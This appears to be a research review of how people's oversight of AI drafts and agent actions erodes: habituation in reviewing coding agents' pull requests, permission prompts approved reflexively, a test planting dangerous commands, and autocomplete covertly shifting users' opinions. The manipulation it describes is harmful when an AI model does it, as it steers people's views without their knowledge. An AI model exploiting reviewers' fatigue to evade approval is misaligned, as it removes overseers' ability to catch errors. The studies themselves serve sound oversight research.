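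Studies of AI drafts in daily use tend to report one average for the whole period, which wouldn't show whether clinicians read carefully in the first month and skimmed by the last. The five-week pilot in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* found no change in the time staff spent reading messages. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians at a non-English-speaking hospital started from the draft for 58 percent of messages, far more than in the American deployments. Drafts sped up their writing, but they took longer before acting on a message, so they saved no time overall.

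The best long-run evidence comes from programmers who review code written by AI.

### Seven months of code review

An AI coding agent is a program that can write and change software with little supervision. On GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, the agent submits its work as a pull request, which is a proposal to change a project. A human reviewer can approve the proposal, ask for changes, or comment without deciding either way.

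Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked at what happened as people reviewed more of these proposals. They used public records from the first seven months of 2025 and selected the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten proposals from agents such as GitHub Copilot, Devin and OpenAI Codex. Together they submitted 11,429 reviews.

The researchers sorted the reviews into tenths by the reviewer's experience at the time. Approvals rose from 27.9 percent of reviews in the first tenth to 42.4 percent in the last. The rate barely moved over the first four tenths and then climbed unevenly. Requests for changes halved, from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Nearly all the other reviews must have been comments without a decision.

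Busy reviewers strongly influence these figures, because 52 of the 400 people did at least 50 reviews each. Yu and colleagues therefore also compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews. On average, a reviewer's approval rate rose from 30.5 to 36.6 percent. About 52 percent of reviewers became more approving, 28 percent became less approving and 20 percent didn't change.

The median reviewer did only 17 reviews, or eight or nine in each half, so one extra approval would change their approval rate for that half by about 12 points. Many of the individual changes must be noise. But noise should raise and lower rates about equally often, and nearly twice as many reviewers had their rates rise as fall.

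### Other explanations for the rise

The agents may have improved during 2025, in which case approval should have risen with the date rather than with each person's experience. Yu and colleagues fitted a statistical model for each of 343 reviewers, predicting approval from the date and the number of reviews the person had already done. More experience went with more approval for 65 percent of the reviewers, while a later date did so for only 46 percent. This suggests that experience mattered more. However, experience always rises with the date, and 17 reviews are not many for separating their effects.

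The agents might also have moved on to easier work. The typical proposal changed about as many lines as before, which counts against this, but size is only a rough guide to difficulty. Renaming something throughout a project can change hundreds of lines and still be simple to check.

Reviewers might instead have become more lenient towards everyone. To test this, the researchers collected 11,415 reviews of code that people had written for the same projects. The approval rate for human proposals fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, while the rate for agents' proposals rose from 30.7 percent in January to 41.7 percent in July.

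General leniency can't easily explain that pattern. But the comparison is between groups, because too few individuals had enough reviews of both kinds in both periods. The human proposals may also have become harder to get right, if programmers had begun handing their simpler jobs to agents.

Among people who reviewed code from more than one agent, approval rates rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Devin and Codex, between 8.7 and 9.8 points. The researchers take this as a sign that the reviewers were changing, since a single agent's improvement wouldn't affect how people treated the others. But the companies updated all three agents during the year. Among all repeat reviewers, only the rise for Copilot was statistically clear.

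Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality, which is the study's main gap. If later proposals were better, reviewers were right to approve more of them, and rational trust would explain the trend as well as carelessness does.

Controlling for the date doesn't fully solve this problem. People may learn which jobs an agent does well and how to describe them. If reviewers also assign the agents' work, as some presumably do, the proposals each person sees would improve with that person's experience, whatever the month. Their approval rates would then rise together for several agents but not for human code. Yu and colleagues found this pattern, which could arise without anyone reading less carefully.

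### Fewer comments and longer delays

Yu and colleagues nevertheless favour habituation, mainly because reviewers wrote fewer comments on specific lines of code. These comments fell 22 percent, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate stayed steady wrote about as many as before. The researchers argue that people who had only come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect the code as closely as before.

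The trouble is that comments measure what reviewers found to say, not how closely they looked. A careful reviewer has little to say about good code. Much of the drop could also follow automatically from the rise in approvals. Suppose that approvals never carry comments and that every other review carries an average of 1.4 comments throughout. The averages for the first and last tenths would then be

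$$0.721 \times 1.4 \approx 1.01 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.576 \times 1.4 \approx 0.81$$

where 0.721 and 0.576 are the shares of reviews that were not approvals. The second figure is very close to the 0.79 that the researchers observed. Real approvals sometimes carry comments, so this overstates the effect, but even if they carry 0.3 comments each, the changing mix explains about two-thirds of the drop. The comments therefore add little to what the approvals already show.

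The median time between an agent submitting a proposal and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half. This is harder to reconcile with rubber-stamping, because people who had stopped reading should have been faster.

This measure starts when the agent submits the proposal, so it includes nights, meetings and other work the reviewer does first. Yu and colleagues suggest that people had a backlog or gave the agents' proposals a lower priority, or that the agents were submitting work at different times of day. They conclude that reviewers spent less time actively inspecting the code, but the data don't measure how long anyone looked at it. An email draft that appears in the evening and is sent after a five-second glance the next morning would produce the same kind of record.

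Habituation also seems to need more repetition than most of these reviewers had. In Vance and colleagues' field experiment, the odds of rejecting a risky app took about 26 warnings to halve, while the median reviewer saw only 17 of the agents' proposals over up to seven months. Reviewers would have seen human code as well, so they may already have been in the habit of approving, but if that habit explained the increase, approval of human code should have gone up too. Learning what the agents were good at seems a more likely explanation than habituation for the typical reviewer, though not necessarily for the 52 busiest.

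### What reviewers wrote

Reviewers who pay less attention might write vaguer comments. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, tested this in September by reanalyzing data from the same 400 people and 11,429 reviews. They confirmed the rise in approval, but a reanalysis shouldn't count as independent evidence.

The researchers measured four features of the language in 10,104 comments: how varied the vocabulary was, how unpredictable the words were, how often comments referred to specific pieces of code, and whether they asked a question, proposed an action or included code. None of the four declined reliably with experience. For example, the share of comments that asked a question, proposed an action or included code was 73.3 percent in the first tenth and 70.7 percent in the last, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

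Half of the comments had 11 words or fewer, which is little text for such measures. But the researchers also found no reliable decline among comments of at least 15 words.

This result is evidence against the idea that reviewers gradually became less attentive to everything. They could still have read some proposals properly and approved others unread, because an unread proposal produces no comments to analyse. Similarly, if an email sender edited fewer and fewer drafts but made each edit as carefully as ever, a study of only the edits would show no change.

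The content of the comments did change over time. The researchers used a language model to measure how similar the comments were in meaning. A person's later comments differed from their earlier ones more than they would have if the order had been random. Different people's comments changed in different ways.

Yu and colleagues interpret this as a change in personal style, but it could also be a change of subject, since someone who moves from a project's login page to its database will write about different things. Either way, it is a weak warning sign. A classifier that used these distances to decide whether comments came from the later half of a person's history scored 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.71 for always guessing "later". Changes in approval also tended to come before changes in how technical the comments were, so monitoring the language would probably give no early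 warning.

The June paper says that approval of human-written code declined, while the September paper describes no trend over the same months. Neither reports a rise, which is enough to argue against general leniency.

### Approving what an agent does

Coding agents also ask for permission while they work, for example before running a command that deletes files. These requests resemble one-click replies more than whole pull requests do, because the text is short, one keystroke is enough to answer, and the person wants to get on with something else. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Dhanorkar and colleagues (2026) wrote in October that no study had examined how developers decide on these individual requests. The companies that make the agents do have some figures.

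Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, including many with its coding agent, Claude Code. Blockchain News reports that new users let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20 percent of sessions, and that this rose to more than 40 percent after 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

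Someone who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing a request, but someone who has turned the requests off has to interrupt it. Experienced users may therefore have replaced refusals with interruptions, which would reconcile these trends. At least some of them were evidently still watching, though it's impossible to tell from the figures whether they caught more or fewer of the agent's mistakes than new users did.

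The experienced users were also an unusual group. Anthropic says its figures on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and it published the study on 18 February 2026. So anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day, and people who didn't trust the agent would rarely have used it that much.

Some of the rise may have a cause other than trust. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, and some users may have changed the settings to suit themselves once they knew the product, according to Anthropic's text as reposted by The Greek Courier.

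Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a more direct test. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked on code in an environment built for the study. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring.

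Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused the dangerous command. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

This study measured a catch rate, which the code review studies did not. The rate fell steeply with repetition, but over a single session rather than months. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start. The testers also had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic was using the results to justify replacing most human approvals with an automated check.

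Anthropic's figures from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Users approve 97 percent of permission requests, which the company takes as a sign that many are clicking reflexively. Most of the requests are probably harmless, though, so a careful person would approve nearly all of them too.

Anthropic also reports that 62 percent of users have at some point bypassed the requests altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for the commands an agent runs on their computer. Any long-run study of approvals would have no further data on these users once the requests stopped. The same would happen in email if users tired of approving messages and switched to automatic sending. Those still approving each message would be the more patient users, so average care could appear steady while the number of messages sent unread grew.

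### People who became more cautious

In some studies, people became warier of an assistant as they got to know it. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era*, gave GitHub Copilot to 16 programmers who use screen readers, software that reads the contents of a screen aloud. The participants rated ten statements after a first session and again after two weeks of using Copilot in their own work. Average agreement with one of them, that Copilot wouldn't lead them into bad habits such as accepting code they didn't fully understand, rose from 5.0 to 6.1 out of 7.

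Participants also seem to have changed which modes they used. In the first session, they most often used one in which Copilot plans and carries out a task by itself. Of the 15 follow-up participants, 12 said they frequently used a mode that doesn't change files without confirmation, and 10 said they frequently used the more independent mode. One participant let the model "do its thing" at first, but found that it went off track without guidance and began telling it not to change any code yet.

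The study's design may have encouraged this caution. The researchers had revised the first session's tasks until the AI couldn't solve them in a single attempt, so participants saw it fail early and had good reason to keep checking it. People whose email program drafts acceptable replies from the first day wouldn't have the same reason.

The rating is weak evidence. It was the only one of the ten to change significantly, with a p-value of 0.02. If nothing had changed and the ten answers were independent, there would still be about an 18 percent chance of at least one result that strong. The rating also measures confidence rather than checking, and confidence can be a poor guide to behavior, as it was for the pilots who said they would never shut down an engine because of a false alert.

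A single bad experience can have a similar effect. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), an interview study of people who use language models regularly, describes a participant who had let a model write code so often that they forgot how to write it themselves. After a failure, they restricted the model to tasks that didn't need complete accuracy. This resembles the imagined email user who starts checking again after a complaint. However, the participant's lab also introduced rules against some uses of the model, which would have made it harder to slip back into the old habit.

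### Five days with a chatbot

In *Tailored to you*, a much larger study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an ordinary chatbot, one that remembered their earlier conversations, or one that had information from a survey the person had filled in.

After the last conversation, participants listed unusual uses for a paperclip and were promised a bonus for plausible ones. An AI assistant offered 20 suggestions to copy, ten of which the researchers had classed as impossible, such as slicing a loaf of bread. People who had talked to the personalised chatbots accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others did. Those whose chatbot had remembered them accepted more of the plausible suggestions, by about half a suggestion on average, but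 this difference might not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Participants did the paperclip task only once, so it compares people who had used different chatbots but can't show whether anyone became less careful over the five days. Accepting more of the plausible suggestions isn't a failure of checking, since those suggestions were good. Some of the "impossible" uses are also debatable, such as replacing a compass needle, which a magnetised paperclip can do.

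In the daily surveys, people in all three groups said they were increasingly likely to take the chatbot's advice, and they rated it as more competent with each session. Their ratings of how appropriate its responses were did not change.

So people came to think more highly of the chatbot without finding its answers more appropriate. Perhaps some had tried the advice and found it worked, but five days is a short time to repair a friendship. They may have taken the lack of obvious failures as evidence of competence. However, the changes were small, and people's saying they would follow advice doesn't show that they would follow it without thinking.

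### How far code review resembles email

The code studies show that reviewers approved more with practice, but not that they became less careful. If they did, people answering email probably would too, since they mainly want to reply, whereas a code reviewer's task is to find faults.

Email senders could be more careful than code reviewers because a draft takes less effort to check. A proposed code change may affect hundreds of lines in a part of the project that the reviewer hardly knows, while a 70-word draft takes about 20 seconds to read and usually concerns the sender's own plans. Software projects often have automated tests and other people who will see the code later, and programmers can usually undo a bad change. A reviewer who skims may be relying on these protections, which an ordinary email lacks once it is sent.

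It also matters whose name is on the work. GitHub shows publicly who approved a proposal, but everyone involved can see that an agent wrote the code. A suggested reply reaches the recipient as the sender's own words. Fear of embarrassment may keep people reviewing messages to a client or a boss for much longer than they would review an agent's code. It is less likely to keep them reviewing routine messages, such as the tenth confirmation of a delivery time that day.

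Email users also get through suggestions much faster. Someone who handles ten drafts a day would reach the median reviewer's 17 reviews on the second day and the busiest reviewers' 50 by the end of the first week. If checking declines with repetition, most of the decline could happen within weeks, and a study that began six months after people started using the software would miss it.

Review may also decline more for some kinds of reply than for others. Claude Code users rejected 3 percent of permission requests but 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for approval. Part of the gap is probably because plans need correcting more often than routine commands do. But a plan also describes what the user is trying to achieve, and people have opinions about that. A long draft to a colleague about a disputed budget is more like a plan, while "Thanks, received" is more like a permission request.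 Senders could keep reading the first kind for years after they stopped reading the second, as long as they could tell from the incoming message which kind of reply it needed.

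## What less review does to messages and to human control

When senders stop reading drafts, recipients get the software's wording unedited. How much this matters depends on how that wording differs from what senders would have written. Factual errors are the obvious difference, but researchers have also found effects on tone, how recipients see the sender, and people's opinions.

### A tilt towards yes

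Short suggested replies tend to be cheerful. In *I Can't Reply with That*, Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues (2021) cite a small study of Allo, a Google messaging app, in which 43.8 percent of the suggested replies were positive and 3.95 percent were negative. They also examined 8.3 million suggestions that Microsoft's Outlook showed to a sample of North American users in 2019. Those suggestions were shorter and more positive than the full set of replies the system could suggest. The ones people clicked were shorter and more positive still, but by a smaller margin, so the software's selection contributed more to the shift than users' choices did.

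Some of this positive tone is how people write email anyway. In Wenker's experiment at two German companies, 78 percent of the suggestions written by employees were positive, compared with 86 percent of those from Google's software. But Google's were also more strongly positive, averaging 0.55 on a scale from −1 to +1, against 0.36 for the human ones. Everyone answered the same 12 emails, yet employees who saw Google's suggestions sent replies averaging 0.58, compared with 0.47 for those who saw the human ones.

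Wenker attributes the difference to priming, meaning that the suggestions unconsciously changed what people wanted to say. A simpler explanation is that the employees used a suggestion about nine times out of ten, so their replies were mostly the suggestions. The replies would then have been more cheerful even if what people wanted to say had not changed, and the recipient gets the same message under either explanation.

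Differences in effort may add to the tilt toward positive replies. Robertson and colleagues interviewed 15 employees of a large technology company, and some felt that a refusal needs an explanation, which short suggestions don't include. Accepting then takes only a tap, but declining politely also means typing a sentence or two. In Wenker's experiment, replies were even more positive (0.64) when employees had only a few seconds for each email, although they used fewer suggestions. Hurried people may avoid refusals because they take longer to write, but the experiment didn't test that.

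Robertson and colleagues worry about cases where a suggested "yes" could do harm. Someone asked to work over the weekend might be offered "Yes, absolutely", or someone asked for an opinion of a poor talk might be offered "Yes, it was perfect". People who read these replies before sending them can tell what they are agreeing to, but those who don't may commit to weekend work by accident.

### Failures of tact

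Robertson and colleagues studied which replies people object to by pairing short emails with unsuitable replies, most of them taken from a commercial email system with little or no change. The 132 pairs covered seven kinds of problem. Some replies were rude, unprofessional, confusing or too effusive. Others clashed with the mood of the email, used an idiom from another culture, or guessed someone's gender. The researchers collected 9,504 ratings from 259 paid judges.

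The judges considered replies that clashed with the mood of the message the least appropriate, even worse than rude ones. In one example, a person writes that the doctor found them in good health, and the reply is "That's too bad". A sender would only have to glance at this reply to reject it.

Other problems were easier to overlook. The judges gave fairly high ratings to replies that guessed a person's gender, such as "Let me know what he says" about an unnamed doctor. But when the researchers asked them to improve the same replies, judges often objected to the guess, mentioning it in more than 80 explanations. People apparently miss things when they ask only whether a reply will do, so a sender who reads a draft that way has reviewed it, but not very thoroughly.

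The judges changed the reply in 70.2 percent of tasks, and were about seven times as likely to add words as to remove them. They often added a "thank you" or "sorry", so courtesy may be one of the first things lost when people send short replies unedited. The 70.2 percent figure doesn't measure how often Outlook made unsuitable suggestions, because the researchers had chosen the pairs for their faults. The judges may also have been fussier than they would be with their own email.

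### How recipients see the sender

Suggested replies can also improve what people think of each other. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, paired 438 online workers to discuss a policy issue by text for about seven minutes. They randomly assigned each person, independently of their partner, to see suggested replies from Google's software or not. Participants didn't know whether their partner could see any.

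People who tap suggestions may differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. The researchers instead used the random assignment to estimate the effect of use. In its simplest form, this method divides one difference by another:

$$\text{effect of use} = \frac{Y_1 - Y_0}{U_1 - U_0}$$

Here *Y*₁ and *Y*₀ are the average ratings people gave to partners with and without access to suggestions. *U*₁ and *U*₀ are the shares of those partners' messages that were suggested replies.

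By this estimate, sending more suggested replies made a person seem more cooperative and made the partner feel closer to them. The partner also wrote more positively in return, even after the researchers excluded suggested replies the partner had sent.

The method assumes that access to suggestions affected the ratings only through the suggestions people sent. If seeing suggestions also changed what people typed, the estimate would overstate the effect of sending them. The researchers found little sign of this in people's tone. Access made their messages more positive overall, but there was no clear difference in the messages they typed themselves.

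By contrast, the more often participants thought their partner had used suggested replies, the less cooperative and more dominant they rated that partner. This is only a correlation, and people may be quicker to suspect a partner they already dislike. Suspected use was also only weakly correlated with actual use (r = 0.22), which accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in suspicion. Some people therefore probably got worse ratings for suggestions they never sent.

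The researchers excluded six pairs who had mostly clicked suggestions, because these pairs had not had a meaningful conversation. These people came closest to sending replies without review. Suggested replies made up 14.3 percent of messages on average, and the benefits at that level might not extend to someone who accepts nearly every suggestion.

Suspicion that a message was written with AI may do harm because people treat a message partly as evidence of the sender's effort. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) argues that people treat a message labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. A kind note then earns its sender less credit, though by the same reasoning a boast should do less damage. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) cites an experiment in which people thought someone who used AI to write or change messages was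 making less effort, which could lower their satisfaction with the relationship.

Recipients may become more suspicious as they learn that only some messages come from software. Stanford HAI's *When AI Writes Your Email* (2020) describes a study of Airbnb hosts' online profiles. Readers trusted the profiles equally whether they were told that people had written them all or that AI had helped. When told that the profiles were a mixture of the two, they lost trust in any that seemed formulaic or odd.

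An inbox is now that kind of mixture. Senders who don't read a draft leave in stock phrases that show it was written by AI, which they could have removed if they had read it. We should therefore expect replies sent unread to arouse more suspicion than edited ones, but no one seems to have tested this.

### The influence of suggestions people decline

Suggestions can affect people who never use them. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two Cornell-led experiments with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized testing. Some wrote alone, while others had an autocomplete tool that offered phrases of about 24 words. The researchers had set the tool to favour standardized tests.

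Afterwards, the people with the tool reported opinions nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than the people who wrote alone. Roughly 30 percent of those with the tool accepted none of its words, but their opinions shifted too, so declining a suggestion doesn't remove its influence.

The people who declined every suggestion weren't a random group, so they might have started with different opinions. But *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), an earlier study in this line of research, found that people who disagreed with the software accepted fewer of its suggestions. If that was also true here, those who declined everything would have started further from the tool's position, which makes the shift harder to attribute to their initial opinions.

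In the second experiment, researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, fracking or one of two other topics. The opinions of people who had the tool again moved towards its position, while the control group's did not. Warning some participants about the bias beforehand did not reduce the shift, nor did telling others about it straight afterwards. "Nothing helped", the Cornell researcher Mor Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

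Taking more time may not help much either. In the 2023 study, people who spent four to six minutes on a short post still expressed different opinions depending on which view the software was biased toward.

Most of the Cornell participants thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced. A catch rate wouldn't measure this kind of influence, because the suggestions may contain no mistakes to catch.

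The experiments used autocomplete with a deliberate political bias, so they can't show how much ordinary suggested replies change people's minds. The researchers also measured opinions soon after the writing task, and the effect may fade. Seeing the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect than seeing them as suggestions while typing. A sender who reads a finished draft, rejects it and writes their own reply might therefore change their mind less than these participants did.

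Hohenstein and colleagues found no clear effect of unused suggestions on tone, perhaps because a phrase like "Sounds good" contains no argument. A long draft about a disputed budget does, and a careful reader may come to share the opinion in it, while someone who sends it unread may pass that opinion on without adopting it. Reading drafts closely may therefore protect recipients better than it protects the reader's own views.

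### How approval could wear away

Less review could also weaken the requirement that a person approve each message. People may approve so many good drafts that approval becomes a formality, while the software records the accepted replies as endorsed and learns from them. Because replies go out faster, people may also come to expect more of them, which leaves less time to read each one. Approving every message could then seem pointless, and someone might drop the requirement.

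Researchers have observed something like the first step outside ordinary email. Most physicians in Biro's study sent replies with serious mistakes, and in code review, approval rates rose with experience. For ordinary email, this step is plausible but untested.

Other people may still rely on the sender's approval even when it is only a formality. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a complaint that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". A company that counts on senders to catch mistakes may put less work into preventing them. Approval without reading could then be worse than no approval at all, because a company with no approval step would know it had to check the drafts some other way.

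Accepted replies may shape later suggestions, though this has been only partly observed. Robertson and colleagues describe a known loop in predictive text, in which the software learns from users' logged choices and its suggestions then shape their next choices. They note that developers often judge suggestions by how many clicks they get. These counts include any replies people sent without reading them.

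A program that imitates its user's style could develop a more personal version of this loop if it learns from everything in the sent folder, including its own drafts. In an invented example, *h* is the share of enthusiastic sentences in what a person writes unaided. The software's drafts contain *d* more than the sent mail it last learned from, and the person sends a share *u* of all their mail as unedited drafts. The share of enthusiastic sentences in their sent mail eventually settles at

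$$s = h + \frac{u}{1-u}\,d$$

The person's own writing limits the loop until very little of their mail is still written by them. Suppose *h* is 20 percent and *d* is 5 percentage points. If the person sends a quarter of their mail as unedited drafts, *s* is about 22 percent. At 60 percent unedited it is 27.5 percent, and at 90 percent it is 65 percent.

This example assumes that the person's style stays the same, but Hohenstein's participants wrote more positively when their partners sent suggested replies. A company could break the loop by excluding unedited drafts from the data the software learns from. No one has tested whether such drift happens in any email product.

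Laboratory evidence suggests that people can pick up a bias from software. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their answer in about a third of the trials where the AI disagreed, and almost never where it agreed. Working with a biased AI also made participants more biased, though judging faces is a very different task from writing email.

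The next step is that faster replies raise the number of messages people have to answer. In Hohenstein's experiment, access to suggestions did make people reply faster, increasing the number of messages sent per minute by 10.2 percent. If quick replies create pressure to keep up, a person's use of suggested replies should also have sped up their partner, but it didn't clearly do so. Seven minutes is a short time for expectations to change, so this is weak evidence against the step. Robertson and colleagues leave the question of whether suggestions lead people to answer more mail to future research, so the rise in volume remains untested.

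Email volume would also have to rise a lot before people ran out of time to read drafts. Suppose someone answers ten emails a day, taking four minutes to write each reply, and needs only one minute to read and approve a draft. Drafts reduce the daily total from 40 minutes to 10, so the person would have to answer 40 emails to use up the original 40 minutes. But if an employer notices the saving and fills the other 30 minutes with meetings, even an eleventh email leaves less than a minute to read each draft.

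In Wenker's study, hurried employees accepted fewer suggestions, but their replies were only about a sentence long. Hurried people might behave differently with a draft of several paragraphs, because writing a replacement takes much longer than tapping Send.

Some email assistants can already send messages without approval, and Anthropic has replaced most human approvals in its coding agent with an automated check. It is plausible that people choose such settings because approving messages has come to feel pointless, but this is untested.

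The argument doesn't depend on every step. Anthropic's case for removing most approvals from its coding agent was that they caught little, and it didn't rely on a change in volume or on feedback from accepted suggestions. The same could happen with email, so the weak evidence for the middle steps isn't very reassuring.

An average can hide a minority of users who read every draft and correct what they find. If a company drops approval for everyone because most people tap through it, these users lose a check that was working. People who never read the drafts lose little protection, but they also lose the chance to start reading them, for example after a complaint.

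### Responsibility for a message nobody read

A one-click reply may contain a promise to deliver figures by Friday that the sender never read. The recipient will still plan around it. If senders could disown any sentence they hadn't read, recipients couldn't rely on any message that software might have drafted, which now includes most email. This is a good reason to treat senders as bound by the reply, at least when they pressed Send and could have read it first.

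The sender can be responsible for a message without deserving all the blame for its mistakes. The software's maker chose to have the program fill in a date it might get wrong, and an employer may have set a pace that leaves no time for checking. Some mistakes, such as an old booking code, are hard to detect even with care. Holding the sender responsible settles who has to put things right, but does little to prevent mistakes the sender had no realistic chance of noticing.

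According to Stanford HAI, the communication researcher Jeff Hancock compares AI assistants to the lawyers and accountants people already delegate to. But he notes that responsibility for an AI assistant's errors is unclear, and that the assistant may serve the interests of the company that owns it. Software also can't explain a mistake and answer for it as a lawyer can, so responsibility has to fall on the people who made, bought or used it.

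*Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and personal relationships, describes an experiment in which participants tended to blame the AI when a conversation went badly. Robertson and colleagues note that this could even improve relations between the two people. But if the recipient doesn't know that AI drafted the message, the sender takes the blame. A sender who later explains that AI wrote it also admits to not having read it.

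Sending an unread reply is worse when it carries a notice saying that someone reviewed it. If a San Diego physician fails to read a reply before sending it with the default line saying that they "reviewed and edited" it, they make a false statement to the patient, even if the medical advice is sound.

### What Article 14 covers

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe it is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to enable the people overseeing those systems to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the output.

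Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page places it in the chapter on them. High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products and systems for listed uses in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Ordinary email isn't a listed use. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a tendency to produce automation bias doesn't make a system high-risk, so a one-click reply button wouldn't come under Article 14 just because practically nobody reads the reply before tapping.

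Article 14 might not do much for email even if it applied. It requires the provider to enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system, where motivation and working conditions also affect it. That organisation has to assign competent people to oversight, but doesn't have to make them aware of the bias. Awareness may not be enough anyway. In the Cornell experiment, people who knew the software was biased shifted their opinions as much as those who didn't, though being swayed by software is different from failing to check a date.

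Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. Before finding that someone relied too much on a system, a court would need to know what the right decision was, and for many high-risk decisions nobody can say for certain. In an email, a wrong date would be easier to prove than an overly agreeable reply.

### When less oversight is reasonable

Many messages don't need much oversight. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* says that subtle manipulation may not matter much in a "banal email". Robertson's interviewees found suggested replies most useful for confirmations and acknowledgements, which one described as usually the last and least important messages in an exchange. If people spend less time reading "Thanks, received", they can spend more on messages where a mistake would hurt someone, so catching few errors in routine replies could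 be a sign of good judgement.

This depends on people being able to tell the messages apart, and they do seem to consider who will read a reply. Robertson's judges were willing to send 35.6 percent of replies unchanged to a supervisor, compared with 39.6 percent to a parent. The difference is small, even though one judge thought a reply could get the sender fired. But the replies were designed to be unsuitable, so many may have seemed wrong for any recipient.

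The content of a message is a less obvious clue to whether it needs careful review. "Yes, absolutely" can look routine even when it commits the sender to a weekend of work, and the child's ketoacidosis in Biro's simulation also looked routine.

People may use the time they save for other work or to go home earlier, rather than for more important messages. That could still be a good use of the time, but it wouldn't make up for mistakes in replies they sent without reading.

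An experiment could test whether people who get suggested replies to routine messages give more attention to important ones. Someone other than the participants would decide in advance which messages were important. All participants would write their own replies to those, and a randomly chosen half would get suggested replies for the routine messages. If the saved attention goes to the important messages, the group with suggestions should make fewer mistakes in answering them. If both groups make the same number of mistakes and the group with suggestions only finishes sooner, the suggestions saved time but did not make people more careful.

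A second experiment would offer drafts for every message and compare how the catch rates for routine and important ones change over some months. If people were shifting their attention sensibly, the catch rate would fall for routine drafts and hold steady or rise for important ones. If both fell, people would be carrying their habits from routine messages over to important ones. The researchers should also plant a few serious mistakes in messages that look routine, because people who judge messages by appearance will miss them.

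## Designs that try to keep the sender reading

An email program can try to keep people reading before a draft appears, in the draft, when the sender taps Send, and after the message has gone. Most of these measures slow people down. The goal is for people to catch more mistakes, but only some of the studies measured whether they did, mostly in tasks other than email.

### Asking for an answer first

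One remedy is to ask people for their own answer, or at least their intention, before showing them the software's. A sender who has already decided on Wednesday then has something to compare with a draft that proposes Tuesday. Psychologists class such prompts as cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt a quick decision so that the person has to think about it. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and a pause before settling on a diagnosis.

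In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but in a quarter of the questions it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates. In one design, people answered alone and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these designs with ones that showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and with no AI.

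When the AI was wrong and its suggestion appeared immediately, people picked the right ingredient to remove in only 8 percent of cases. The forcing designs raised that to 27 percent and reduced how often people followed the wrong suggestion from 64 to 48 percent. But people without any AI got 49 percent of the same questions right, so the designs recovered a little less than half of the lost accuracy.

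Across all questions, the forcing designs made almost no difference (57 percent right, compared with 56). Since three of every 12 suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that when the AI was right, people did about five points worse with the prompts. Vasconcelos and colleagues also note that the prompts reduced reliance on correct suggestions. This drawback should be milder in email, because a sender who rejects a good draft can write an equally good reply, but it would occur often, since most drafts are sound.

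Participants who trusted a design less, or were less keen to use it often, tended to do better when the AI was wrong. A company that let users pick their favourite design might drop the one that helped them catch the most mistakes. On average, though, people disliked the forcing designs only mildly. They rated them as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but the difference in how much they wanted to use them (3.62 against 3.78) could be due to chance.

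The researchers also worried that the prompts mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, only those people clearly improved at choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient, from 8 to 29 percent and from 9 to 26 percent. The session took about 15 minutes, which was too short to show whether people would start answering the prompts without thinking.

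Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing prompts failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric assessments of violence risk. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research suggesting that such prompts can worsen automation bias, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians.

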